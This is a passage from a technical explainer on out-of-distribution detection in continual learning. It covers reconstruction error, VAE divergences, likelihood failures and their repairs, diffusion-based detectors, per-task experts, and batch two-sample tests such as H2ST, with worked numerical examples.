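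For their energy results, He and Zhu set the temperature to 1,000. At that temperature, the negative energy is nearly a constant plus the average of all the logits, and the largest logit no longer dominates it. This criterion is rather different from the usual energy at $T=1$, so the results don't show how well the usual version would have performed.

The test is also easier than real use because every new task contains only new classes. He and Zhu leave mixtures of new and familiar classes to future work, although their food app would receive such mixtures.

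Aguilar and colleagues later tested He and Zhu's criterion on a learner trained with human labels. The criterion's advantage over the highest probability shrank from about 5 points of AUROC to 1.3 points with ten new classes per task and 0.8 points with twenty. One likely reason is that this learner's training already corrects the bias towards new classes, leaving less for the criterion to correct.

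## When does reconstruction error expose an unfamiliar input, and when does it miss one?

An autoencoder can score how unfamiliar an image is without any labels. It learns to compress and rebuild one kind of image, so it should do worse on other kinds. The digit reader's owner could train one on unlabelled digits and flag every image whose rebuilt copy differs too much from the original. This would miss any letter the network rebuilds well, and deep networks often rebuild images well even when they are quite unlike the training images.

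### What the error measures

For an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$, the usual score is the squared difference between the image and its copy, summed over the pixels:

$$e(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

For agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) sets the threshold from the training data alone. It flags an action or a state if its reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on that data. Setting the threshold on held-out data would be safer, because a network tends to reconstruct its own training examples a little better than new ones of the same kind.

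Reconstruction error measures how far an input lies from the surface that the autoencoder has learned, but not how rare the input is along that surface. Suppose the known data are points on the horizontal axis between (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the code has room for one number. The best linear autoencoder stores the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so its learned surface is the whole axis. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0, 0), an error of 1, so it flags that point. It rebuilds (10, 0) perfectly and therefore misses it, although this point is ten times as far from the centre as the farthest known point.

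A deep autoencoder can learn a curved surface that might happen to end where the data end, but the training loss doesn't penalise good copies of inputs that never occur in training. An autoencoder trained on digits may learn to reconstruct pen strokes in general, and it will then also reconstruct a letter A. A smaller code limits this but makes the copies of digits worse. If its code held two numbers instead of one, the autoencoder in the example could copy every point in the plane and would detect no unfamiliar inputs.

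Comparing images pixel by pixel can also score a nearly correct reconstruction worse than a poor one. Take a black image with a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. A decoder that draws the line one pixel too far to the right gets 40 pixels wrong, while one that draws nothing gets only 20 wrong. Mundt and colleagues similarly object that a model that rebuilds every image perfectly but slightly shifted can have a worse loss than one that gets the details right in only part of the image.

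### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also constrains the codes. For each image, its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent dimension $j$. Together these describe a small Gaussian cloud of codes, $q(z \mid x)$. The model draws a code $z$ from the cloud, and the decoder turns it into a probability distribution over images, $p(x \mid z)$. Training maximises

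$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder makes the original image probable, and its negative is the reconstruction loss. If the decoder treats each pixel as Gaussian with a fixed variance, this loss is the squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the cloud and a prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. For Gaussian clouds it is

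$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

In one dimension, a cloud with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a divergence of 0.82 nats, and one with $\mu = 10$ and the same $\sigma$ has a divergence of 50.3 nats. So if a VAE encoded the point (10, 0) at $\mu = 10$, the divergence would show that the point is unfamiliar even though the reconstruction error did not. Some detectors use the divergence as a separate criterion for this reason.

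The weight $\beta$ sets how much detail the codes can carry. In an experiment by Mundt and colleagues with 60 latent dimensions, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.05 cut the reconstruction loss on test digits from 142 to 93 nats and raised the divergence from 6.6 to 28.3 nats. The classifier attached to the same codes stayed at about 99% accuracy. A reconstruction loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's settings.

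When $\beta = 1$, the objective is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log of the probability density that the model assigns to the image. A VAE can therefore provide a second label-free score, an estimate of the image's likelihood.

### When foreign images look more likely

Using likelihood should fix the fault in the two-dimensional case. A density must integrate to one, so a model can't assign high density everywhere, and a good model of the points between −1 and 1 would give (10, 0) almost no density. Researchers had proposed rejecting low-density inputs since the 1990s.

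In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that generative models can fail badly at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models were a VAE; a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel; and Glow, an invertible network that computes the density exactly. All three assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 images.

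A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, averaging 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow trained on photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, at 1.83 bits per dimension compared with 2.96 for clothing. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

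Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same averages and a smaller spread. Suppose a model has learned that each pixel follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. Unfamiliar pixels with mean 0 and variance 0.25 fall closer to the peak, so their average log density is 0.47 nats higher than that of the training pixels. Over 3,072 independent pixels, the difference is about 1,440 nats. Pixels in real images aren't independent, and the formal analysis is an approximation for a restricted version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood.

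Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the effect more generally to the simplicity of the images. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. They then used the size of losslessly compressed files to estimate the complexity of ordinary images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. The models therefore ranked images in much the same order as an image compressor that had not been trained on CIFAR-10 would.

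### Three repairs to likelihood

Serrà and colleagues subtract the complexity estimate. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with the log-likelihood also in bits per dimension. High values mean OOD. An image that costs the model 2.4 bits and the compressor 1.5 scores 0.9, and one that costs 3.5 and 3.6 scores −0.1, so the first image looks stranger even though its likelihood is higher. The table gives AUROC values for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

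| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction works when the OOD images are much simpler than the known ones. It helps far less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of objects, as a continual learner's next task would. Even the 73.6% is somewhat inflated, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the known data. Measured the same way, unseen CIFAR-10 images, which are not OOD, already reach 61.8%.

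Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came to a similar idea from genetics. They wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a model had never seen, and the likelihood gave an AUROC of only 62.6%. It depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence, a background statistic that unrelated bacteria can have in common. So they trained a second model on sequences with random mutations. The mutations destroy the distinctive patterns and leave the background largely intact. The score is the difference

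$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta_0$ the background model. Low values mean OOD. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

Ren and colleagues report that the ratio did much better than plain likelihood on images and better than existing methods on their bacterial data. But the method's performance depends on the mutation rate, which they chose using a validation set of OOD examples different from the final test set. They say that simulated OOD data can be used when no such examples are available. A continual learner would also have to update two generative models at every task without either forgetting earlier ones.

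The third repair, from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, still uses likelihood but flags data whose likelihood is either higher or lower than that of known data. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, in a region called the typical set. A blank image may likewise have a higher density than any real photograph but almost no chance of being sampled. This is why the test treats high likelihood as a possible sign of unfamiliar data. It succeeded in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

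Serrà and colleagues point out that the typicality test is designed for batches of inputs of the same type. Averaging over a batch makes small differences in likelihood visible, but the digit reader receives letters mixed in with digits. For a single image, the test can only detect a likelihood outside the normal range for known images. It provides little evidence that an image is unfamiliar if the new class is as complex as the old ones.

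### Diffusion models and the return of reconstruction

Much of the recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The detector adds noise to the input, lets the model restore it and measures the difference from the original. The noise limits how much the model can copy, as the small code does in an autoencoder. With more noise, the model has to fill in more from what it has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes reconstruction as the main strategy for diffusion-based detectors, although some newer ones use only the noising process. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that diffusion likelihoods also depend strongly on how complex an image is, so likelihood isn't an easy alternative to reconstruction.

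Reconstruction error can also be higher for known images than for OOD ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains this with known data on two parallel sheets and OOD data on the plane halfway between them. If the sheets are at heights 1 and −1, the model can't tell under heavy noise which sheet a point came from, so it minimises its expected squared error by guessing a height near 0. That guess is wrong by about 1 for every known point and almost right for every OOD point. Under light noise the model can identify the sheet, so known points have the lower error.

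They also derive a general formula. Let $U_p$ be the average error that the best possible denoiser for known images makes on known images, and $U_q$ the error that the best denoiser for OOD images makes on OOD images. Let $M$ be the average squared difference between the outputs of these two denoisers on noisy OOD images. Then, if the detector uses the denoiser for known images,

$$\text{error on OOD images} - \text{error on known images} = (U_q - U_p) + M$$

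The mismatch $M$ is never negative, so it can only raise the reconstruction error of OOD images relative to that of familiar ones. But if the OOD images are easier to denoise than the training images, $U_q - U_p$ is negative and may outweigh $M$. Javid and colleagues estimated both terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the reduction in error that came from the house numbers being easier to denoise, so their raw reconstruction error stayed below that of the familiar photographs. Likelihood failed on the same pair of datasets for much the same reason.

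DUO adds a second signal by nudging the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measuring how strongly the features in one of the denoiser's intermediate layers respond. In the example with two sheets, a small nudge to a point halfway between them can shift the model's estimate towards either sheet, so the response is large where the reconstruction error is misleadingly small. The detector standardises both signals on held-out known images and adds them with fixed weights. It uses the layer whose response best separates known images from rotated and flipped copies of them. This is reasonable for photographs but could select a poor layer for digits, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

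Javid and colleagues compared DUO with older detectors on twelve pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROC values, with the known dataset first in each pair.

| Detector | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity correction | 57.6% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 46.0% |
| Typicality test | 70.1% | 71.4% | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| DDPM-OOD (reconstruction) | 81.7% | 94.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
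| EigenScore (uncertainty of the denoiser) | 83.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% |
| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% |

The complexity correction does much worse on house numbers than the 95% that Serrà and colleagues measured with Glow. Javid and colleagues list it among the diffusion-based detectors, so the difference probably comes from the underlying generative model. DDPM-OOD, which measures denoising errors across noise levels, reaches 94.4% on the pair for which the raw error was inverted. The inversion therefore depends on how one measures reconstruction error.

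New classes of similar photographs remain difficult to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, reconstruction alone performs below chance and DUO reaches only 65.7%. The comparison also does not test learning in stages. DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the known data and a set of known images to standardise its signals, and a continual learner would have to update both after each task. Detection itself is fairly fast, at 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, against 3.62 for DDPM-OOD.

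### What forgetting does to the signal

A shared autoencoder forgets like any other network. Mundt and colleagues measured this in their VAE with an attached classifier as it learned five pairs of MNIST digits in sequence. The first four columns of figures below give the average reconstruction loss, in nats, on the *first* pair after each step. "Filtered replay" trains on generated images after discarding those whose codes lie unusually far from every known class. The fine-tuned model has no protection against forgetting. The last column gives the loss on the newest pair for the model that keeps all its data.

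| Step | All data kept | Filtered replay | Unfiltered replay | Fine-tuned | Newest pair, all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 126.8 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 81.9 | 160.4 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 64.3 | 71.7 | 90.6 | 126.9 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 65.0 | 77.2 | 101.6 | 123.2 | 85.9 |

For the fine-tuned model, the loss on the first pair doubles as soon as the second pair arrives. It peaks at the third step and then falls somewhat, perhaps because the later digits have strokes that are more useful for drawing the first two. Filtered replay limits the increase to about 15 nats over the whole sequence.

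Suppose someone sets a threshold of 90 nats for such a model after the first pair, when the average loss is 62. One step later, the average familiar digit scores 126.8 in the fine-tuned model, so the detector rejects most of the digits it should accept. With filtered replay, the average digit of the first pair still passes at the end, but the margin has shrunk from 27 nats to 13, and false alarms will be more common.

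The last column shows that some digits are harder to rebuild even without forgetting. Even with all its data kept, the model has an average loss of 88.8 nats on the second pair just after learning it, so a threshold of 90 would reject a large part of that pair. The owner therefore has to reset the threshold after every task, using examples from all tasks so far. A new threshold can't fully correct the problem, because the losses on different tasks change by different amounts. After the fifth step, the fine-tuned model has an average loss of 123.2 on its oldest digits and 92.0 on its newest. Any threshold high enough to accept the old digits will also accept OOD inputs that a threshold set for the new digits would reject.

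The size of this effect depends on the data and the decoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned model's loss on the first pair of classes rose from 210 to 307 nats, compared with 210 to 223 with filtered replay. On spectrograms of spoken digits, the fine-tuned model's loss rose only from 423 to 433 nats, although its accuracy on the first pair fell from 100% to zero. Mundt and colleagues also tried a decoder that predicts each pixel partly from its neighbours. With unfiltered replay, its loss on the first pair of MNIST digits stayed between 100 and 103 nats, while accuracy dropped to 57%.

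So a steady reconstruction loss doesn't prove that the model remembers its classes, and Mundt and colleagues themselves warn against reading these losses in isolation. A steady loss makes a fixed threshold easier to use. But if a decoder rebuilds forgotten classes as well as ever, it may be relying on local patterns that many foreign inputs share, and the error would then be little help in detecting those inputs.

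### One autoencoder per task

If training on new data spoils an old autoencoder, one can stop training it. Expert Gate, which Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars proposed in 2017, gives every task its own classifier, called an expert, and its own small autoencoder. At test time, all the autoencoders rebuild the features of the image, and the errors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ decide which expert answers:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i / t)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j / t)}$$

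where $t$ is a temperature. The system loads the expert with the highest $p_i$. The errors also help in training. If a new task's own autoencoder has an error of $e_{new}$ on the new data and an older one has $e_{old}$, the two tasks have a relatedness of $1 - (e_{old} - e_{new})/e_{new}$. Errors of 2.0 and 2.2 give 0.9, and the new expert starts from the most closely related old one.

Freezing the autoencoders keeps their errors on old tasks constant, so a threshold for each task would stay valid, but the softmax doesn't use one. As with logits, it depends only on the differences between the errors. With $t = 2$, errors of 1 and 3 give the first expert a probability of 73%, and so do errors of 20 and 22. In the second case, both autoencoders reconstructed the image poorly, so it probably belongs to neither task. To reject a letter, the digit reader would have to use the smallest error itself.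 Expert Gate also needs a signal during training when a new task begins.

CN-DPM, which Lee, Ha and colleagues introduced in 2020, works that out for itself. Each of its experts combines a classifier with a generative model, a VAE, so that it can judge both the label and the image. When a labelled example $(x, y)$ arrives, the learner compares the existing experts with a hypothetical new one:

- for an existing expert $k$, the score is $N_k \, p_k(y \mid x) \, p_k(x)$, where $N_k$ is roughly the number of examples it has taken so far;
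- for a new expert, the score is $\alpha \, p_0(x, y)$, where $p_0$ describes an expert that has seen no data and $\alpha$ sets how readily the learner adds experts.

If the new expert wins, the example goes into a short-term memory. Once the memory is full, the learner trains a new expert on the stored examples. OOD detection therefore determines how the model grows, and a missed detection has lasting effects because the learner then trains the wrong expert on the example.

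CN-DPM has the same problem with likelihood, since an expert trained on animal photographs might assign a high $p_k(x)$ to a house number. During training the label helps, because that expert should give a low $p_k(y \mid x)$ to a class it has never seen. At test time there is no label, so the choice of expert depends on $p_k(x)$ alone. Comparing likelihoods between experts is also risky when some have learned simpler images than others. Both systems also grow as experts are added, and keeping the experts separate limits what they can learn from one another.

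### Training reconstruction and classification together

A third option is to use reconstruction to improve the features and detect unfamiliar inputs with another criterion. CROSR (Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition), a 2019 method by Yoshihashi and colleagues, does this for classifiers that learn all their classes at once. At several depths of the classifier, a narrow side branch compresses the features into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from these codes. Training minimises the classification and reconstruction losses together.

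CROSR scores an image by joining the classifier's outputs to the codes and applying OpenMax's distance test to the combined vector, without thresholding the reconstruction error. An image that the decoder reconstructs well can therefore still count as unknown if its code lies far from those of every known class. This test would easily catch the point (10, 0) from the two-dimensional case, because its code is 10 and all the known codes lie between −1 and 1.

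The joint VAE of Mundt and colleagues follows the same logic. Both methods need class labels, so they lose reconstruction's original advantage of not needing them.

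## What can a divergence between distributions detect?

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A detector can apply it to a single image, by comparing the distribution over latent codes that a VAE assigns to the image with the VAE's prior, or to a batch, by comparing the features of many new images with features stored earlier. A batch comparison can reveal a change too small to show in any one image, but it doesn't identify the images responsible.

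### Distance from the prior

The KL divergence between any two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. A variational autoencoder (VAE) computes this divergence in training, as the term that keeps the codes close to the prior. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. With one latent variable and a standard Gaussian prior, the formula from VAE training reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, so a code with mean 3 and variance 1 scores 4.5 nats, and one with mean 0 and variance 1 scores zero. This criterion is attractive for a continual learner because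 the prior stays the same from task to task, so it needs no labels or stored examples.

*Anomaly Detection for Skin Disease Images Using Variational Autoencoder* (2018) separates the VAE loss into this divergence and the reconstruction term, to see how useful each is alone. *Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (2026) splits the divergence further, into how badly the code fits a learned prior and how spread out the code is. The paper's argument is that the prior helps to describe familiar inputs, so their codes can be spread out, while unfamiliar inputs get concentrated codes. The two terms can distinguish codes whose total divergence is the same. With a standard Gaussian prior, for example, a very precise code at the centre ($\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 0.1$) and a vaguer code away from it ($\mu = 1.9$, $\sigma = 1$) both have a divergence of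 about 1.8 nats.

### Where the known codes lie

The prior is a modelling choice and may describe the known data badly. Suppose a VAE with one latent variable encodes 0s around 3 and 1s around −3, each with variance 1. Every known digit then scores about 4.5 nats. A letter encoded at 0 with the same variance scores zero, so the criterion ranks it as more familiar than any digit. An attached classifier makes such gaps more likely because it pushes the classes apart, and a small $\beta$ only weakly penalises codes for straying from the prior.

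The distribution that does describe the known codes is the aggregate posterior, the average of the clouds of all $N_t$ training images available after task $t$, including replayed ones:

$$q_t(z) \approx \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{n=1}^{N_t} q_t(z \mid x_n)$$

In the example, the prior has a density of 0.40 at 0 and 0.004 at 3. The aggregate posterior has a density of 0.004 at 0 and 0.20 at 3, which reverses the ranking and correctly marks the letter as the unfamiliar input. For this reason, Mundt and colleagues warn against using a code's high density under the prior as evidence that the image is familiar.

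*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) rewrites the VAE objective to show that training pulls the aggregate posterior towards the prior. But training can still leave holes, which are regions with high probability under the prior but no codes from the training data. One remedy is a more flexible prior, such as a learned mixture of Gaussians. Another is to estimate the density of the known codes after training and score new inputs against that estimate.

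Both remedies have drawbacks. Mundt and colleagues object that using the aggregate posterior as the prior is difficult in high dimensions, can overfit and often adds settings to tune. They avoid estimating it by fitting extreme-value limits around each class, which requires labels again. A mixture with one Gaussian per class would come close to the class-wise Mahalanobis distance. The aggregate posterior also changes with every task, so a learner that scores against it has no fixed reference.

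### Four ways to compare batches

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel $\kappa$, a similarity that is 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For reference features $x, \tilde x$ and new features $y, \tilde y$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, \tilde x) + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y, \tilde y) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, y)$$

If both batches come from the same distribution, similarity within and between them is equal and the result is zero. If each batch consists of a single repeated point and the two points are far apart, the result approaches 2. The learner must store a sample of reference features, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size.

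The Fréchet distance summarises each batch as a Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The learner stores only the reference mean and covariance, so the distance between two batches with the same mean and covariance is zero, however much their distributions differ in shape.

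The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For samples of equal size, computing it means finding the pairing of points that minimises this movement. This is slow in many dimensions, but in one dimension sorting both samples gives the pairing. For example, the samples (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 6) pair up with movements of 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. The sliced version projects the features onto many directions and sorts the values along each. The KL divergence is infinite between distributions that don't overlap, but the Wasserstein distance still reflects how far apart they are. The learner has to store a sample for this measure too.

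A two-sample test uses a measured difference between two samples to decide whether they plausibly come from the same distribution. A permutation test pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the one between the original samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions for a single feature. A classifier test trains a new classifier to tell reference data from new data. If its accuracy on held-out examples is clearly above 50%, the distributions differ. All three tests need a stored reference sample.

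### What a batch result leaves out

Suppose the reference feature has a standard normal distribution and a batch contains some outliers centred four standard deviations away, also with variance 1. If 5% of the batch are outliers, its mean is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ and its variance is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 16 = 1.76$. In one dimension, the squared Fréchet distance is

$$d^2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2 = 0.2^2 + (1.327 - 1)^2 \approx 0.15$$

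With 50% outliers, the mean is 2, the variance is 5 and the squared distance is about 5.5.

The smaller value is hard to interpret. A batch in which every input has moved by 0.38 standard deviations also scores 0.15, so that score could mean a few very strange inputs or a slight change in all of them. A batch of ten familiar inputs also scores about 0.15 on average, by chance alone.

With the KS test, detecting a share of outliers ten times smaller requires a batch about a hundred times larger. In this example, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is about 0.48 with 50% outliers and 0.048 with 5%. At a significance level of 5%, the first gap is significant with roughly 16 inputs in each sample, and the second with roughly 1,600.

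In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to measure this dependence. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and combined some of these changes. They then tried several ways of compressing the images before testing for a change. The best method ran a KS test on each softmax output of an ordinary classifier and corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the share of cases in which it detected the change.

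| Share of batch affected | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The new data needed no labels, but the classifier used to compress them had to be trained on labelled data. With MMD, the best compression came from an autoencoder with random weights, which needs no labels. Given 50 inputs, this combination detected 40% of the changes, compared with 47% for KS tests on the classifier's outputs.

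Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether a given input is OOD. The classifier test can list the inputs it most confidently assigns to the new data for a person to inspect, but it performed badly with 100 inputs or fewer. They suggest that a detector for individual outliers may be more suitable when only 10% of a batch is anomalous.

A test can also give a significant result when none of the inputs are unfamiliar. Removing examples of one class changes only the class proportions, yet the KS tests detected this change 70% of the time with 10,000 inputs. A run of forms full of 1s could likewise trigger an alarm in the digit reader. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, because the 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right.

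Larger batches increase a test's power without making its alarms more meaningful, because they also make harmless differences like this easier to detect. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches using a learned model of the known data. The method's false alarms on held-out known data rise with batch size because small errors in the learned model become detectable.

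### H2ST

*H2ST* (hierarchical two-sample tests; Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) adapts the classifier test to continual learning. In its setting, test images come without task labels, and tasks may share class labels. A medical system might learn lung X-rays and then liver scans, each with a class called "normal", so it must identify the task to determine which organ a prediction of "normal" refers to.

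H2ST keeps a small classifier for each learned task and works through the tasks in order:

1. The current network encodes the new image and a randomly drawn stored image from task 1.
2. The classifier for task 1 guesses, for each feature vector, whether it comes from the stored data or the new data.
3. The classifier then trains on both vectors with the correct answers. Because it guesses before it trains, its accuracy isn't inflated by having already seen the new image.
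4. From the $2w$ guesses on the last $w$ pairs, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true accuracies consistent with the number of correct guesses.
5. If the interval contains 50%, the classifier can't tell the data apart. The learner accepts the image as part of task 1 and stops. Otherwise it moves on to task 2, and an image that every task rejects counts as OOD.

With $w = 10$ there are 20 guesses. If 14 are correct, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 88% and the learner accepts the image. If 15 are correct, it runs from 51% to 91% and the learner rejects the image for that task.

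The interval replaces a threshold on a score. The user must still choose the window $w$ and the significance level, but these mean the same thing on every dataset, while a suitable energy threshold depends on the network.

H2ST treats inputs as familiar when it fails to find a difference between them and the training data. A new classifier is right only about half the time, so it accepts unknown inputs until it has learned to recognise them. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in the supplement to *H2ST* (2025), a task classifier with ten hidden layers adapted too slowly and accepted many out-of-distribution images, while one with a single hidden layer did best.

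The main experiments covered seven image datasets. The table gives averages for learners trained with experience replay. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted inputs that were known and the share of known inputs that the detector accepted. MORE is an earlier continual learner that uses stored examples of old tasks as OOD data during training.

| Detector | F1 | Correct task |
|---|---|---|
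| H2ST | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Same classifiers without the hierarchy | 75.4% | 84.1% |
| MORE | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Maximum logit | 56.4% | 32.7% |
| Energy | 55.5% | 32.1% |
| Highest probability | 54.3% | 27.0% |

With GEM, which uses stored examples to restrict updates that would harm old tasks, H2ST reached an F1 of 89.1%. With nine known tasks, the hierarchy also reduced the time per input from 22.0 to 16.7 milliseconds, because the learner stops at the first task that accepts the image.

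The lead over the single-image criteria is large, but those criteria did badly. In the runs with five tasks, the first detection round contains 2,000 known and 6,000 OOD images, and each of the next three contains 4,000 known and 6,000 OOD. A detector that accepts every image as known would average an F1 of 52.9% on these runs and about 51% across all seven datasets. So energy and the highest probability barely improved on having no detector, even though Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds for both using the true answers.

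H2ST also had the advantage of using neighbouring inputs, while the other criteria were applied to each image alone. Averaging the energy over the same window would have made the comparison fairer. In deployment, a window can also hide an isolated unknown input. Suppose one letter arrives among nine digits from a known task. Even if the classifier always recognises the letter, it gets only about half of the other 19 inputs right, for a total of about 10.5 out of 20. This is close to chance, so the learner accepts the letter. The method is therefore better suited to unknown inputs that arrive in long runs.

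The results for other stream layouts fit this interpretation. With 8,000 OOD images per round and 1,000 known images from each of up to two recent tasks, H2ST reached an F1 of 91.3% on CIFAR-100. With 2,000 OOD images and 4,000 known images per task, it reached 52.9%, whereas accepting every image as known would have scored about 87%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement with more OOD images partly to the extra training the task classifiers receive.

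Each task appears as known data only in the two rounds after the learner trains on it, so the high scores are weak evidence about whether H2ST still recognises tasks it learned long ago.

The method's performance also depends on how many images it stores. With 40 stored images per task, the average F1 was 41.0%, and it rose to 68.9% with 100, 86.5% with 200 and 91.4% with 300. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to poor coverage of the old tasks. Repetition may also contribute. Drawing a stream of 2,000 images from 40 stored ones repeats each about 50 times, so the classifier could learn to recognise those particular images and reject new examples of the same digits.

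Pooling all the old tasks into one reference fails for a more basic reason. A run of 0s and 1s differs in distribution from a mixture of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s, so the test correctly separates them, even though the learner should recognise the 0s and 1s as part of the mixture. On MNIST, the F1 of a single pooled classifier fell from 97.2% after one task to 8.2% after two, because it rejected nearly all the known digits.

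### Changes of task in an unlabelled stream

Batch tests are better suited to detecting when a stream has moved to a new task, because the whole stream changes together and no image has to be judged individually. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares each incoming batch with a buffer of recent features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. DINOv3 stays frozen while the learner continues to train.

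Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how the features vary together in the batch and in the buffer. The printed formula works only if both contain the same number of images, so the natural reading is that it compares their covariance matrices. The measure first subtracts the mean of each set, so moving every feature vector by the same amount doesn't change the similarity.

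One low similarity $C_t$ may be noise, so a running total collects the evidence:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\tilde\mu_t - C_t) - \kappa_d\,\tilde\sigma_t\big)$$

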